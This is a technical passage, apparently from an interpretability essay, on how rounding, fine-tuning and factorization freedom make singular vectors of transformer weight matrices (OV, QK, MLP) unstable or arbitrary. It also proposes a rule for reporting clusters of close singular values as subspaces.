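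Vu (2010), in *Singular vectors under random perturbation*, gives a related example. Adding the matrix with rows (−ε, ε) and (ε, ε) to the matrix with rows (1 + ε, 0) and (0, 1 − ε) gives the matrix with rows (1, ε) and (ε, 1). The singular values are still exactly 1 + ε and 1 − ε, but the singular vectors have turned by 45°, however small ε is. Comparing two checkpoints of a network by their singular values alone would miss this rotation.

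As ε shrinks, both of Vu's matrices approach the identity matrix while their singular vectors stay 45° apart. So no rule for picking singular vectors can vary continuously with the matrix near a tie between singular values. PyTorch's documentation includes a warning about this discontinuity.

### How much of one vector enters another

For larger matrices there is a formula that works as long as the turns are small. Let E be the change to the matrix M, and write the new versions of uᵢ and vᵢ as

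uᵢ′ = uᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ  and  vᵢ′ = vᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼvⱼ

where j runs over the other terms. The new vectors must satisfy (M + E)vᵢ′ = σᵢ′uᵢ′ and (M + E)ᵀuᵢ′ = σᵢ′vᵢ′. Take the dot product of the first equation with uⱼ and of the second with vⱼ, and drop every product of two small quantities. This leaves

σⱼbⱼ + uⱼᵀEvᵢ = σᵢaⱼ
σⱼaⱼ + uᵢᵀEvⱼ = σᵢbⱼ

Solving the pair for aⱼ gives the share of uⱼ that enters uᵢ:

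aⱼ = (σᵢ uⱼᵀEvᵢ + σⱼ uᵢᵀEvⱼ) / (σᵢ² − σⱼ²)

Swapping uⱼᵀEvᵢ and uᵢᵀEvⱼ gives bⱼ, the share of vⱼ added to vᵢ. If the matrix has more rows than columns, uᵢ also gains a share uᵀEvᵢ/σᵢ of each left singular vector u that has no corresponding right singular vector.

Okša (2007), in *Correction of Errors in the First-Order Perturbation Expansions of Singular Vectors*, showed that a standard textbook by G. W. Stewart had a minus sign instead of a plus in the numerator of the first-order formula. For the 2 × 2 matrix with δ = η = 0.001, the minus sign would give a turn of about 0.03°, while the exact turn is 22.5°. The correct formula gives η/(2δ) = 0.5 radians, or 28.6°, which is too large because the formula is accurate only for small turns. With η = 0.0001 it gives 2.9°, which matches the exact answer.

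Adding and subtracting the two shares shows how the read and write sides move together:

aⱼ + bⱼ = (uⱼᵀEvᵢ + uᵢᵀEvⱼ) / (σᵢ − σⱼ)
aⱼ − bⱼ = (uⱼᵀEvᵢ − uᵢᵀEvⱼ) / (σᵢ + σⱼ)

The gap between the two singular values appears in the denominator only for the sum of the left and right rotation angles. When the values are close to each other but far from zero, this sum can be large while the difference between the angles stays small, so the left and right vectors rotate by nearly the same amount. This is the approximate version of both sides sharing one matrix R. When both values are close to zero, the difference can also be large, and the two sides begin to rotate independently.

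The same denominator, σᵢ² − σⱼ², appears in the PyTorch documentation's warning about SVD gradients. Training a network through an SVD requires differentiating the singular vectors with respect to the matrix, and these derivatives grow without bound as two singular values approach each other.

### Principal angles and the span of a cluster

In the 2 × 2 example, the two vectors can only turn within the plane, and the plane itself can't move. Something similar holds for a cluster inside a large matrix, but stating it requires a measure of distance between subspaces that doesn't depend on the basis chosen for each.

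Principal angles compare two subspaces independently of the basis chosen for each. Let the columns of V and V′ be orthonormal bases of two k-dimensional subspaces. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) defines the k principal angles between them as the angles whose cosines are the singular values of the k × k matrix VᵀV′. Rotating either basis within its subspace multiplies VᵀV′ by an orthogonal matrix, which leaves its singular values unchanged. In three dimensions, tilting a plane by 10° about a line inside it gives principal angles of 0° and 10° between the original and tilted planes. Rotating the basis vectors by 45° within the original plane gives principal angles of 0° and 0°, because the plane itself doesn't change.

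The sine of the largest principal angle also equals ‖P − P′‖, where P and P′ project onto the two subspaces and ‖·‖ is the spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value. If the largest angle is 3°, every direction in either subspace lies within 3° of the other subspace.

Chandler Davis and William Kahan bounded this angle for symmetric matrices in 1970, and Per-Åke Wedin extended the result to singular vectors in 1972. For the span of the first j singular vectors, O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2013), in *Random perturbation of low rank matrices*, give the convenient form

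sin(largest angle) ≤ 2‖E‖ / (σⱼ − σⱼ₊₁)

The bound holds for both the read and write directions. For any other group of singular values, we can stack M and Mᵀ into a symmetric matrix and apply the version of the Davis-Kahan theorem in Tran and Vu (2025), *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*. The bound is then π‖E‖ divided by the smallest distance between a singular value in the group and one outside it. If the matrix is rectangular, the distance from the group to zero is also included when finding the smallest distance. A sine never exceeds 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative.

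These bounds do not depend on the distances between singular values within the group. The earlier example can be extended to a 3 × 3 matrix with 1.001, 0.999 and 0.5 on its diagonal and 0.001 everywhere else. The off-diagonal entries turn the first two singular vectors by about 22.5° within their plane, but they tilt the plane itself by only about 0.16°, because the third singular value is about 0.5 away. Here ‖E‖ = 0.002, so the bound on the sine of the plane's tilt is 2 × 0.002/0.499, which corresponds to about 0.46°. For the first vector alone, the bound on the sine is 2 × 0.002/0.002 = 2, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1.

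Yu and colleagues also show that if a group of singular values has clear gaps on both sides, some orthogonal matrix rotates the group's new basis close to its old one, even if no individual vector matches. Their bound uses singular values from the original matrix only, whereas the earlier theorems use values from both the original and perturbed matrices.

The sum of a whole cluster's terms also changes predictably under a small perturbation. *Perturbation expansions and error bounds for the truncated singular value decomposition* (2020) has an example with σ₁ = σ₂, in which a small perturbation changes the best rank-two approximation by 0.3016. A first-order formula predicts that change with an error of 0.0043, although the individual singular vectors are not unique.

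Netlib's *Further Details*, part of the guide to the LAPACK library that PyTorch uses on a CPU, gives one error bound for single vectors and another for the span of a cluster. According to the same source, computed singular vectors are always very nearly perpendicular to each other, however far they are from the true ones. Checking that UᵀU = I therefore can't reveal a rotation. In *Fast computation of error bounds for all eigenpairs*, Rump and Lange compute mathematically guaranteed error bounds. For a cluster, they bound a basis of its span instead of each vector.

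### Worst-case bounds and ordinary noise

The Davis–Kahan and Wedin bounds hold for every perturbation E of a given size, including one chosen to rotate the singular vectors as much as possible. *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025) points out that this worst case requires a special interaction between the noise and the matrix.

O'Rourke and colleagues tested how pessimistic this bound can be. They took a 400 × 400 matrix of rank two, with a top singular value of 200 and a gap of 8 between its two singular values, and randomly added +1 or −1 to each entry. Such noise has ‖E‖ of about 2√400 = 40, so the bound on the sine is 2 × 40/8 = 10. In 400 trials, the sine was nearly always below 0.2, which corresponds to a rotation of less than 12°.

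The first-order formula explains the difference because, instead of ‖E‖, it contains numbers such as uⱼᵀEvᵢ, which measure how strongly the noise links two particular directions. For fixed unit vectors and independent random entries, such a number is typically about as large as one entry of E, here 1. The largest stretch, 40, occurs along directions that are generally almost unrelated to the singular vectors of the original matrix. With the simulation's numbers, the formula gives a typical sine of about 0.13.

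Newer theorems take this into account. Tran and Vu replace part of ‖E‖ with the largest linking number, but they still require a gap of at least 4‖E‖. O'Rourke and colleagues assume the matrix has low rank. Neither result covers the middle of a full-rank weight matrix's spectrum, where thousands of singular values can lie much closer together than ‖E‖.

An idealized example shows what happens there. Let M be a 4096 × 4096 matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and standard deviation s = 0.02, roughly the size of a large weight matrix at the start of training. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, give the expected distribution of its singular values, known as the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a square matrix with n rows, the fraction per unit of length around the value ν is

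√(4s²n − ν²) / (πs²n)

The singular values range from about 0 to 2s√n = 2.56. At the midpoint, ν = 1.28, their density is 0.43 per unit, so 4096 singular values are spaced about 1/(4096 × 0.43) ≈ 0.00057 apart there on average. Trained matrices have different spectra, so this spacing is only a rough guide to scale.

Suppose the entries are now rounded to bfloat16, a 16-bit format common for storing model weights. It keeps eight significant binary digits, so the typical rounding error for entries of this size is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. If the errors are independent with mean zero, ‖E‖ is about 2 × 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ × 64 = 0.0042, more than seven times the spacing. The bound on the sine for a single vector is then above 20.

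The typical turn is much smaller. If e is the rounding error per entry and the singular values are evenly spaced by Δ, each linking number is about e, and the share of the neighbour m places away is typically e/(√2·mΔ). The squares of these shares, summed over both sides, come to (e/Δ)²(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = (e/Δ)²π²/6. The turn is the square root of this sum, about 1.28e/Δ, or 0.074 radians (just over 4°). A label based on the top tokens would probably still apply after a turn this small.

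Real singular values are unevenly spaced, even in a random matrix. Thamm and colleagues use a standard law in which the fraction of spacings below t times the average is 1 − exp(−πt²/4). For t = 0.1 this is about 0.8%. Since a singular value has a neighbour on each side, roughly 1.6% of vectors have a singular value within a tenth of the average spacing of its nearest neighbour. The same rounding typically turns these vectors by about 20° or more.

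Four-bit formats such as MXFP4 and NVFP4 group the entries into small blocks with a common scale. With 15 evenly spaced levels and blocks of 16 or 32 entries, the typical error is nearly a tenth of the standard deviation, or about 0.002 per entry. This is 3.5 times the spacing between neighbouring singular values, so the first-order formula breaks down for close neighbours. The squared shares it predicts add up to less than one half only when the sum is limited to terms more than about 25 places away. Each new vector is therefore a blend of several dozen old ones, whose singular values all lie within about 1% of the full range. A new vector in the middle of the spectrum still comes from old vectors in the middle, but it has little in common with the old vector of the same index.

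Grouping singular vectors does not help when the spectrum is continuous. A group of 100 neighbouring singular values from the middle of such a spectrum is not a cluster, because the gaps at its ends are no wider than those inside it. Vectors near the ends therefore mix with vectors outside the group, and the largest principal angle stays large.

These estimates assume that rounding errors are independent noise. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) models four-bit rounding in a similar way for embeddings and gradients. Fine-tuning, however, changes weights in directions partly determined by the existing network, so the resulting linking numbers may be far larger than those of random noise. For two actual checkpoints, one can subtract the matrices to get E and put it into the formula, or simply compare the two sets of vectors.

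Errors in the SVD computation are tiny by comparison. By Netlib's approximate bound, 32-bit arithmetic with a relative error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ would rotate a typical vector in the middle of this spectrum by at most about 0.015°. If a token list changes completely when the same weights move from a CPU to a GPU, the cause is more likely to be a sign flip or a leftover vector with singular value zero than a rotation.

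### Undefined, unstable and meaningless vectors

A singular vector is not uniquely determined when its singular value is zero or exactly equal to another, so computing it at higher precision does not help. In practice this mainly concerns zero singular values, because random matrices with continuous entries have distinct nonzero singular values with probability one.

How far a singular vector rotates depends on the disturbance. The same vector can be stable under 32-bit arithmetic, rotate by 4° under bfloat16 rounding, and mix with its neighbours until it is unidentifiable under four-bit rounding. To test stability, one can add noise of the relevant size to the weights, repeat the decomposition a few times and measure the angles. If individual vectors move but the principal angles between their original and perturbed spans stay small, the span should be interpreted rather than the individual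 vectors. Choosing particular axes within the span requires a further rule, such as sparsity.

A vector can also pass this test without meaning anything. The top singular value of the random 4096 × 4096 matrix is farther from its nearest neighbour, so bfloat16 rounding turns the corresponding vector by only about 0.3°. Two laboratories would get almost the same vector, even though the matrix was never trained. Stability therefore can't replace evidence from the model's behaviour or a control such as Millidge and Black's random matrices.

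Thamm and colleagues tried to detect learned content from the vectors' entries alone. In a random matrix, the entries of a singular vector follow a bell curve. Most singular vectors in a layer of a trained image classifier did too, and only those with large singular values clearly departed from it. But they caution that learned information can also look random. If a network were trained to imitate another network with random weights, its own weights would look like noise even if the imitation were perfect.

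Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found that deleting small singular values from pretrained transformer language models made their predictions worse, and did more damage after fine-tuning. This is further reason not to dismiss the smaller values, because it is evidence that the deleted part of the matrix matters as a whole. It does not show that each vector in that part has its own meaning. In the earlier example, too, the cities and instruments are real even when every returned vector mixes them.

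## How far apart the singular values of trained networks lie

The comments under Millidge and Black's 2022 post include a disagreement about whether rotation matters in practice. The post originally plotted the singular values of an OV product in GPT-2 medium on a logarithmic scale, running well past the 64th. A reader took nearly all of them to be either about 10 or about 0, and concluded that the singular vectors with values near 10 were probably mixed together, so that only their span was well determined. One of the authors replied that the plot was misleading because the sudden drop after the 64th value stretched the axis so much that the earlier values looked level. A new plot, cut off at 64, showed the values falling roughly exponentially to about 0.6, with a steeper drop over the first few. The author thought that no value was close enough to its neighbour to cause a problem.

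### Testing the reply

The reply gives only the lower endpoint, 0.6, and the upper endpoint of 10 is the reader's estimate from the misleading plot. If the singular values fall from 10 to 0.6 in 63 steps by a constant factor, that factor is (0.6/10)^(1/63) ≈ 0.956, so each value is about 4.4% smaller than the one before. Starting from 20 would make the drop 5.4%, so the result depends little on the estimate. Starting from 10, the gap between neighboring values is about 0.44 at the top of the spectrum and 0.027 at the bottom.

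The first-order formula for mixing can be used with these gaps to estimate how much error the singular vectors tolerate. If independent random errors disturb W_V and W_O, and each singular value is split equally between the two factors, errors of about 22% of the size of a typical entry would turn the top vector by 10°. About 6% would be enough for the bottom vector. Roughly half of the squared angle comes from mixing with the head's other vectors, and the rest from leakage into the 960 directions with singular value zero.

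Rounding weights to bfloat16 causes errors of about 0.17% of a typical entry. Four-bit rounding causes errors of nearly 10%, which noticeably turns the singular vectors with the smallest singular values.

But 4.4% is an average, and a curve that looks smooth can still contain a near tie. *From SGD to Spectra* (Olsen, Fatehmanesh et al., 2025) derives equations in which the squared singular values repel each other during training, as they do in random matrices. This repulsion makes near ties rare but not impossible. If trained heads follow the random-matrix spacing law, which is a guess, about 0.8% of gaps are less than a tenth of the average. GPT-2 medium has 384 heads with 63 gaps each, so about 190 pairs of neighboring singular values would be that close.

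### Query-key products

Some QK products have more closely spaced singular values. The blog post *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* reports spectra for every head of GPT-2 small, which also has d_h = 64. In most heads, the largest squared singular value is about four times the smallest nonzero one, so the nonzero singular values themselves differ by at most a factor of about two, and neighbours differ by about 1.1% on average.

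Many of these heads have singular values much like those of a product of two random matrices. Head 6 of layer 7 stays close to this random baseline, while head 0 of layer 1 has a few singular values far above the rest. The strongest outliers are in the earliest layers. Larger models tend to concentrate more of each head's strength in a few directions, which should make their leading singular vectors easier to determine.

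In some larger models, including GPT-2 medium, the ratio of the largest to the smallest squared singular value is orders of magnitude higher than in GPT-2 small. In the most extreme cases in the post, this ratio reaches the millions, so the smallest singular values are less than a thousandth of the largest. Their singular vectors are nearly as arbitrary as those for a singular value of zero. The post does not determine whether such directions are numerical artefacts or real features of the head.

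Another post, *spectral taxonomy of qk circuits in transformer models*, covers Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 models, up to Llama 3.1 405B. It sorts heads into six classes by the distribution of their squared singular values, and finds that each class average closely follows a gamma distribution. These averages don't show how close two singular values are within a single head. The post also leaves out the position-dependent rotation that these models apply to queries and keys.

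The post computes the singular values by first decomposing the two thin factors, then decomposing a d_h × d_h matrix built from the pieces. This smaller matrix has the same singular values as the full product, without the hundreds of extra zeros. The same method works for OV products and avoids having to discard leftover vectors.

### The crowded bulk and its outliers

An MLP matrix has far more singular values than a head, and the Marchenko–Pastur law shows how tightly they can pack. For an m × n matrix with m ≤ n and independent random entries of standard deviation s, nearly all singular values lie between

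s√n(1 − √(m/n))  and  s√n(1 + √(m/n))

Transposing a matrix doesn't change its singular values, so we can take m = 1024 and n = 4096 for GPT-2 medium's MLP input matrix. With s = 0.02, the law puts all 1024 singular values between 0.64 and 1.92. Near the middle of that range they are about 0.001 apart, or 0.08% of their size.

The table compares this random matrix with the two kinds of head. All the angles are estimates that assume independent rounding errors.

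| Matrix | Average difference between neighbours | Turn from bfloat16 | Turn from four-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV product, top vector | 4.4% | 0.07° | 4.5° |
| OV product, bottom vector | 4.4% | 0.3° | 18° |
| Typical QK product in GPT-2 small, middle | 1.1% | 0.6° | roughly 30° |
| Random matrix of MLP size, middle | 0.08% | 2.4° | blends with many neighbours |

Training pushes some singular values out of the bulk, the crowded range that the law predicts. An outlier far above the upper edge is well separated from the bulk, so noise changes its singular vectors little. Millidge and Black labelled the top 40 directions of each MLP input matrix, which are the most likely to be outliers, and found that vectors past about the hundredth tended to be uninterpretable. They suggested that the network may store little meaning in those later vectors, or that token lists fail to show it.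 Another possible explanation is that vectors within the bulk are mixed together.

An outlier close to the edge can be stable and still misleading. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) uses a standard result about a fixed low-rank signal plus random noise. For noise of size s per entry, a signal of strength λ appears in the sum with singular value

√((λ + s²n/λ)(λ + s²m/λ))

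provided that λ exceeds a threshold, which works out as s(nm)^(1/4). Below the threshold, the singular vectors carry no information about the signal in the limit of large matrices. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix with s = 0.02, the threshold is 1.28 and the bulk ends at 2.56. A learned term of strength 1.6 would appear at 2.62, just outside the bulk. For square matrices, the sine of the angle between the signal's direction and the returned vector is the threshold divided by λ, here 0.8, so the vector would be 53° off. Rounding would barely move it, because the randomness is already part of the matrix.

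### Departures at both ends

Staats and colleagues compared the law with trained matrices from BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. In all three models, query matrices had some large singular values that were clear outliers, while the singular values of attention-output matrices stayed closer to the random prediction. Each of these matrices contains every head in a layer, so one singular vector can combine several heads.

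They also found outliers below the lower edge, especially in MLP matrices. Only rectangular matrices can have these, because the lower edge for a square matrix is zero. A value well below the bulk is also separated from its neighbours, so a small singular value doesn't by itself mean a poorly determined vector.

To see whether the outliers carry learned information, they ran text through the models and computed the main directions of variation in each matrix's inputs. They scored each right singular vector by its largest dot product with any of these directions. (The printed formula has no absolute value, without which the score would depend on arbitrary signs.) In the first MLP matrix of BERT's block 10, the scores exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and were considerably lower in the bulk. The best match by chance in 768 dimensions would be about 0.12.

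These scores are also evidence about rotation. If a data direction lay in the span of k mixed singular vectors and were spread evenly over them, its dot product with each would be 1/√k. A score above 0.5 at the ends therefore means that the best-matching direction isn't spread evenly over four or more vectors. The low scores in the bulk could mean either that this part of the matrix is unrelated to the main data directions or that the SVD has mixed the relevant vectors. Comparing spans instead of single vectors might distinguish the two.

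Staats and colleagues also zeroed a tenth of the singular values at a time in all of Pythia's matrices of one type. Removing the largest tenth raised the model's prediction error most. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. The attention-output matrices were the least sensitive overall. In the published version, they report that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential after fine-tuning. This supports the overlap measurements for the smallest singular values.

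### What the optimizer does to the gaps

Most of this evidence comes from models trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale the update to each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimizer, works on whole matrices. If the accumulated gradient of a weight matrix is G = UΣVᵀ, Muon updates the weights along UVᵀ, so the nonzero singular values of the update are all equal.

Some of this evenness carries over to the trained weights. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 160-million-parameter language models with Muon and with Adam, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Muon gave flatter spectra in the value, output and MLP output matrices throughout training, and also in the query and key matrices. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) reports a similar difference in the query, key and value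 matrices of a 0.5-billion-parameter Llama model. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), the spectra of AdamW models have outliers, while those of Muon models are more even.

Those outlying singular values have the best-determined singular vectors, and Muon seems to restrain these values in particular. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) describes a variant that equalizes only the largest singular values of each update, which was enough to keep the spectrum of the weights stable.

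A flatter spectrum has the same number of singular values in a narrower range. Wang and colleagues use several measures of the spectrum, including the ratio of the 75th to the 25th percentile of the squared singular values. Half of the values lie between these percentiles. In a matrix with 768 singular values, a ratio of 4 would make neighbours in that range differ by 0.18% on average. A ratio of 1.5 would reduce this to 0.05%, and the same noise would rotate the singular vectors more than three times as far. Other common measures are less informative about gaps. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Muon-trained attention weights have a higher stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. But two matrices with the same stable rank can have very different gaps.

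Wang and colleagues also analyse a one-layer model that stores K facts, each linking an input vector e_k to an output vector ẽ_k, where the e_k are orthonormal and so are the ẽ_k. After training with Muon, the weight matrix is nearly proportional to Σ_k ẽ_k e_kᵀ, however often each fact occurred in the data. Each fact is a valid singular term of this sum, but because the model has learned the facts evenly, the singular values are almost equal, and an SVD would probably return mixtures of facts.

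Real networks are less extreme, and the effect depends on the task. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026) reports that AdamW reduced the stable rank of a small language model while Muon preserved it, but that both optimizers preserved it in a small image classifier. It would be sensible to expect fewer isolated singular vectors and larger clusters in a Muon-trained model, and to check the gaps between singular values before interpreting individual vectors.

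### How far the vectors actually move

Direct measurements fit the idea that only isolated vectors are reproducible. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) compares runs of a simple model from different random seeds. When one eigenvalue separates from the bulk, its eigenvector points in the same direction in every run, whereas the bulk eigenvectors are random. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the top singular vectors settle earlier in training than the bottom ones. After the smallest weights were removed and the network was retrained, the top vectors still agreed loosely with those of the original run, but the bottom ones did not agree at all.

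*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares the weight changes from pairs of fine-tuning runs. For each pair, it averages the squared cosines of the principal angles between the spans of the two changes' top 16 left singular vectors. An average of 1 means the spans are identical.

| Pair of runs | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, two seeds | 0.32 | 0.51 |
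| Training on code, two seeds | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 |

If all 16 angles were equal, 0.32 would correspond to 56° and 0.51 to 44°. Rotation inside the 16-dimensional span can't explain the disagreement, since the score ignores it. But the cut-off at 16 is arbitrary and may account for some of it, because a small disturbance can swap directions across the cut-off if the 16th and 17th singular values are close. Similar spectra are poor evidence of similar directions, since SmolLM2 runs on different data scored only 0.12 to 0.13 even though their stable ranks differed by at most 0.014.

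*All-in-One* (2026) measured the rounding errors of four common four-bit quantization methods and found that their distribution is close to a bell curve. This partly supports the estimates in the earlier table, but a bell-shaped histogram doesn't show that the errors are independent of each other or of the weights. Huang and colleagues found that uniform rounding flattens the spectrum of language model embeddings, and argue against treating the rounding as simple additive noise.

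### A rule for reporting clusters

A report on singular vectors should state the kind and size of perturbation it allows for, such as rounding to a certain format or the difference between two checkpoints. A single size isn't enough for a whole model, because rounding errors scale with the weights, and *All-in-One* found that the typical weight in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B can be 3.9 times as large as in another.

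For random errors, the gaps between singular values should be compared with the typical size of a linking number uⱼᵀEvᵢ. By the first-order estimate for evenly spaced values, a vector turns by less than about 10° if the gaps on both sides are at least seven times this size. The 10° threshold is a choice, and a report should state it. Vectors that meet it can be reported individually. Otherwise, the analyst should add neighbours to the group until there is a wide gap at each end, then report the span, the singular values at its edges and the largest principal angle under the stated perturbation. Large groups need the angle check because many small amounts of mixing across the edges add up. Any vector with a small singular value in an OV product also needs it, because the vector can mix with the zero directions. A continuous bulk has no wide gaps, so only the outliers should be described separately.

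Sometimes only a quantized copy of the weights is available. If quantization changes a weight matrix by E, each singular value moves by at most ‖E‖ (Netlib, *Conditioning*), so two singular values less than 2‖E‖ apart in the copy may have been equal in the original.

For example, if a matrix has singular values of 5.00, 3.02, 3.00, 2.97, 1.50 and 0.20, and linking numbers of about 0.02, the required gap is 0.14. The first and fifth vectors can be reported individually, but the second, third and fourth should be reported as one three-dimensional subspace. If the linking numbers were 0.001 instead, the required gap would be 0.007 and all of the first five vectors could be reported individually.

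## Why one head has many pairs of value and output matrices

Some of the singular values discussed so far belong to products such as W_O W_V, and others to single matrices such as W_V. The main problem with a single matrix inside an attention head is that its entries could be quite different and the network could still compute exactly the same function. This is a bigger problem than crowded singular values.

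Take any invertible d_h × d_h matrix S, and replace W_V by SW_V and W_O by W_OS⁻¹. The two changes cancel in the product:

(W_O S⁻¹)(S W_V) = W_O (S⁻¹S) W_V = W_O W_V

Averaging over tokens between these two multiplications doesn't change this result. The attention weights come from W_Q and W_K, which stay the same. Elhage and colleagues point out that the attention weights only mix positions, while W_O W_V acts on each token's vector separately.

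Query and key matrices have the same freedom in plain attention. Replacing W_K by SW_K and W_Q by (S⁻¹)ᵀW_Q leaves W_QᵀW_K unchanged. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) tried this on a trained DistilBERT text classifier, multiplying one of the two matrices in each of 12 heads by a number between about 0.16 and 4.5 and dividing the other by it. No prediction changed, and no output score changed by as much as 0.00001, but a gradient-based ranking of the heads reversed completely.

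### A head that reads plural and past tense

Suppose the first coordinate of the residual stream is 1 for plural words, the second is 1 for past-tense words, and the head doesn't use the rest. Let W_V have rows (2, 0, …) and (0, 1, …), so the first value coordinate is 2 for plural words and the second is 1 for past-tense words. Let the columns of W_O be perpendicular unit vectors o₁ and o₂.

Now let S have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that S⁻¹ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1). The new value matrix has rows (2, 1, …) and (0, 1, …), and the new output matrix has columns o₁ and o₂ − o₁.

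| Token | Original values | New values | Output with either pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2o₁ |
| walked | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | o₂ |
| were | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 2o₁ + o₂ |

For "were", the new pair gives 3o₁ + (o₂ − o₁) = 2o₁ + o₂, the same output as the old pair. The outputs also match when the head averages values. If the head attends equally to "cats" and "walked", the average value is (1, 0.5) with the old pair and (1.5, 0.5) with the new one, and both give o₁ + 0.5o₂.

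The first new coordinate responds to "walked" as well as "cats", so a researcher might label it "words with a grammatical ending". The second still responds to past tense but now writes along o₂ − o₁, which makes it look as if past-tense words suppress whatever plural words promote. Neither description is true of the head as a whole.

Deleting a coordinate has a different effect in each version. At "walked", setting the first original coordinate to zero leaves the output at o₂, while setting the first new coordinate to zero changes it to o₂ − o₁. If the upper right entry of S were 100 instead of 1, the second deletion would leave o₂ − 100o₁. Kim proves more generally that deleting one coordinate can change the product by any amount at or above the product's smallest nonzero singular value, which is 1 in the example, depending only on S. The amount is the square root of the sum of the change's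 squared entries.

### What W_V determines on its own

Each row of SW_V is a combination of the rows of W_V, and multiplying by S⁻¹ recovers the original rows, so the rows of both matrices span the same space. The head can read only from this space, so a stream vector perpendicular to it produces a value of zero for any S.

The singular values and singular vectors of W_V do change. In the example, the singular values go from 2 and 1 to about 2.29 and 0.87. The top read direction, which was exactly "plural", turns about 32° towards "past tense".

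With a suitable S, one can obtain any read directions within that space. Choose an orthonormal basis of the space and write its vectors as the rows of a matrix B. If W_V has full rank d_h, its rows form another basis of the same space, so W_V = CB, where C = W_VBᵀ is invertible. Then choose any positive numbers, put them on the diagonal of a matrix D, and set S = DC⁻¹. This gives

S W_V = D C⁻¹ C B = D B

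DB is already a singular value decomposition, with the rows of B as its right singular vectors and the numbers in D as its singular values. Both were free choices. If all the numbers in D are equal, the singular vectors of the new W_V are not unique, even up to sign.

The same argument applies to W_O. The columns of W_OS⁻¹ span the same space as those of W_O, which is the space the head can write to. A suitable S can make the left singular vectors of W_OS⁻¹ any orthonormal basis of that space, with any positive singular values.

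The same S acts on both matrices, so the two choices aren't independent. For example, setting D to the identity gives the new W_V orthonormal rows and turns W_O into W_O W_V Bᵀ. The new W_O has the same nonzero singular values and write directions as the OV product. Rules that pick one pair impose conditions of this kind.

### Why the product is the matrix to decompose

When W_V and W_O both have full rank, decomposing the OV product also recovers the two spaces that are the same for every choice of factors. The read directions with nonzero singular values span the space W_V reads from, and the corresponding write directions span the space W_O writes to.

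As Kim points out, any quantity that stays the same under every S depends only on the product W_OW_V. Suppose two full-rank pairs, (W_O, W_V) and (W_O′, W_V′), have the same product. The columns of W_O and W_O′ span the same space, so W_O′ = W_OT for exactly one invertible matrix T. Then W_OTW_V′ = W_OW_V, and since the columns of W_O are independent, TW_V′ = W_V. The two pairs therefore differ by S = T⁻¹, so any such quantity has the same value for both.

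A whole attention layer has hardly any more freedom than this. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) state that two plain attention layers that give the same output for every input can differ only in the order of their heads and by one invertible matrix for each head's query-key pair and another for its value-output pair. The theorem assumes that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads in a layer have the same QK product, which is true of almost all possible weights. Two heads with the same QK product would attend identically, so only the sum of their OV products would matter.

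*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes each head by its QK and OV products when matching the heads of two separately trained models. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) also treats these products as the variables that matter, but it allows only rotations of the queries and keys because it multiplies W_Q and W_K by the same matrix. Using (S⁻¹)ᵀ for the queries, as above, removes this restriction.

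Staats and colleagues measured the spectra of query and attention-output matrices, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared value and output matrices trained with Muon and with Adam. Those results describe what training did to the stored weights, but an equivalent network could have very different spectra for the corresponding matrices.

A network's starting weights and optimizer partly determine which pair it ends up with. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows that gradient descent with infinitely small steps never changes the difference W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ, so any imbalance in the random initial weights persists. In a small character-level model trained on Shakespeare, ordinary stochastic gradient descent kept this difference nearly constant, but AdamW didn't. Morrow also ran AdamW while replacing the query and key matrices with an equivalent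 pair every 200 steps, and the overall loss stayed about the same.

### How many numbers are redundant

S has d_h² entries, and almost any choice of them gives an invertible matrix. Each pair of factors therefore contains d_h² more numbers than are needed to specify its product. In GPT-2 medium, W_V and W_O together have 131,072 weights per head, of which 4,096 are redundant. The remaining 126,976 is exactly the number needed to specify a 1024 × 1024 matrix of rank 64.

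The query-key pair has the same number of weights and the same redundancy. If a layer has H heads and d = Hd_h, as is usual in plain attention, the redundant fraction is

2d_h² / (4d·d_h) = d_h / (2d) = 1/(2H)

as Morrow derives. With 16 heads, GPT-2 medium has a redundancy of 1/32, or about 3.1 million of its roughly 101 million attention weights.

Even this small share makes every singular vector of W_V arbitrary. S has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, exactly as many as it takes to specify 64 vectors in a 64-dimensional space, so it can replace the value coordinates with any others.

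### Value biases

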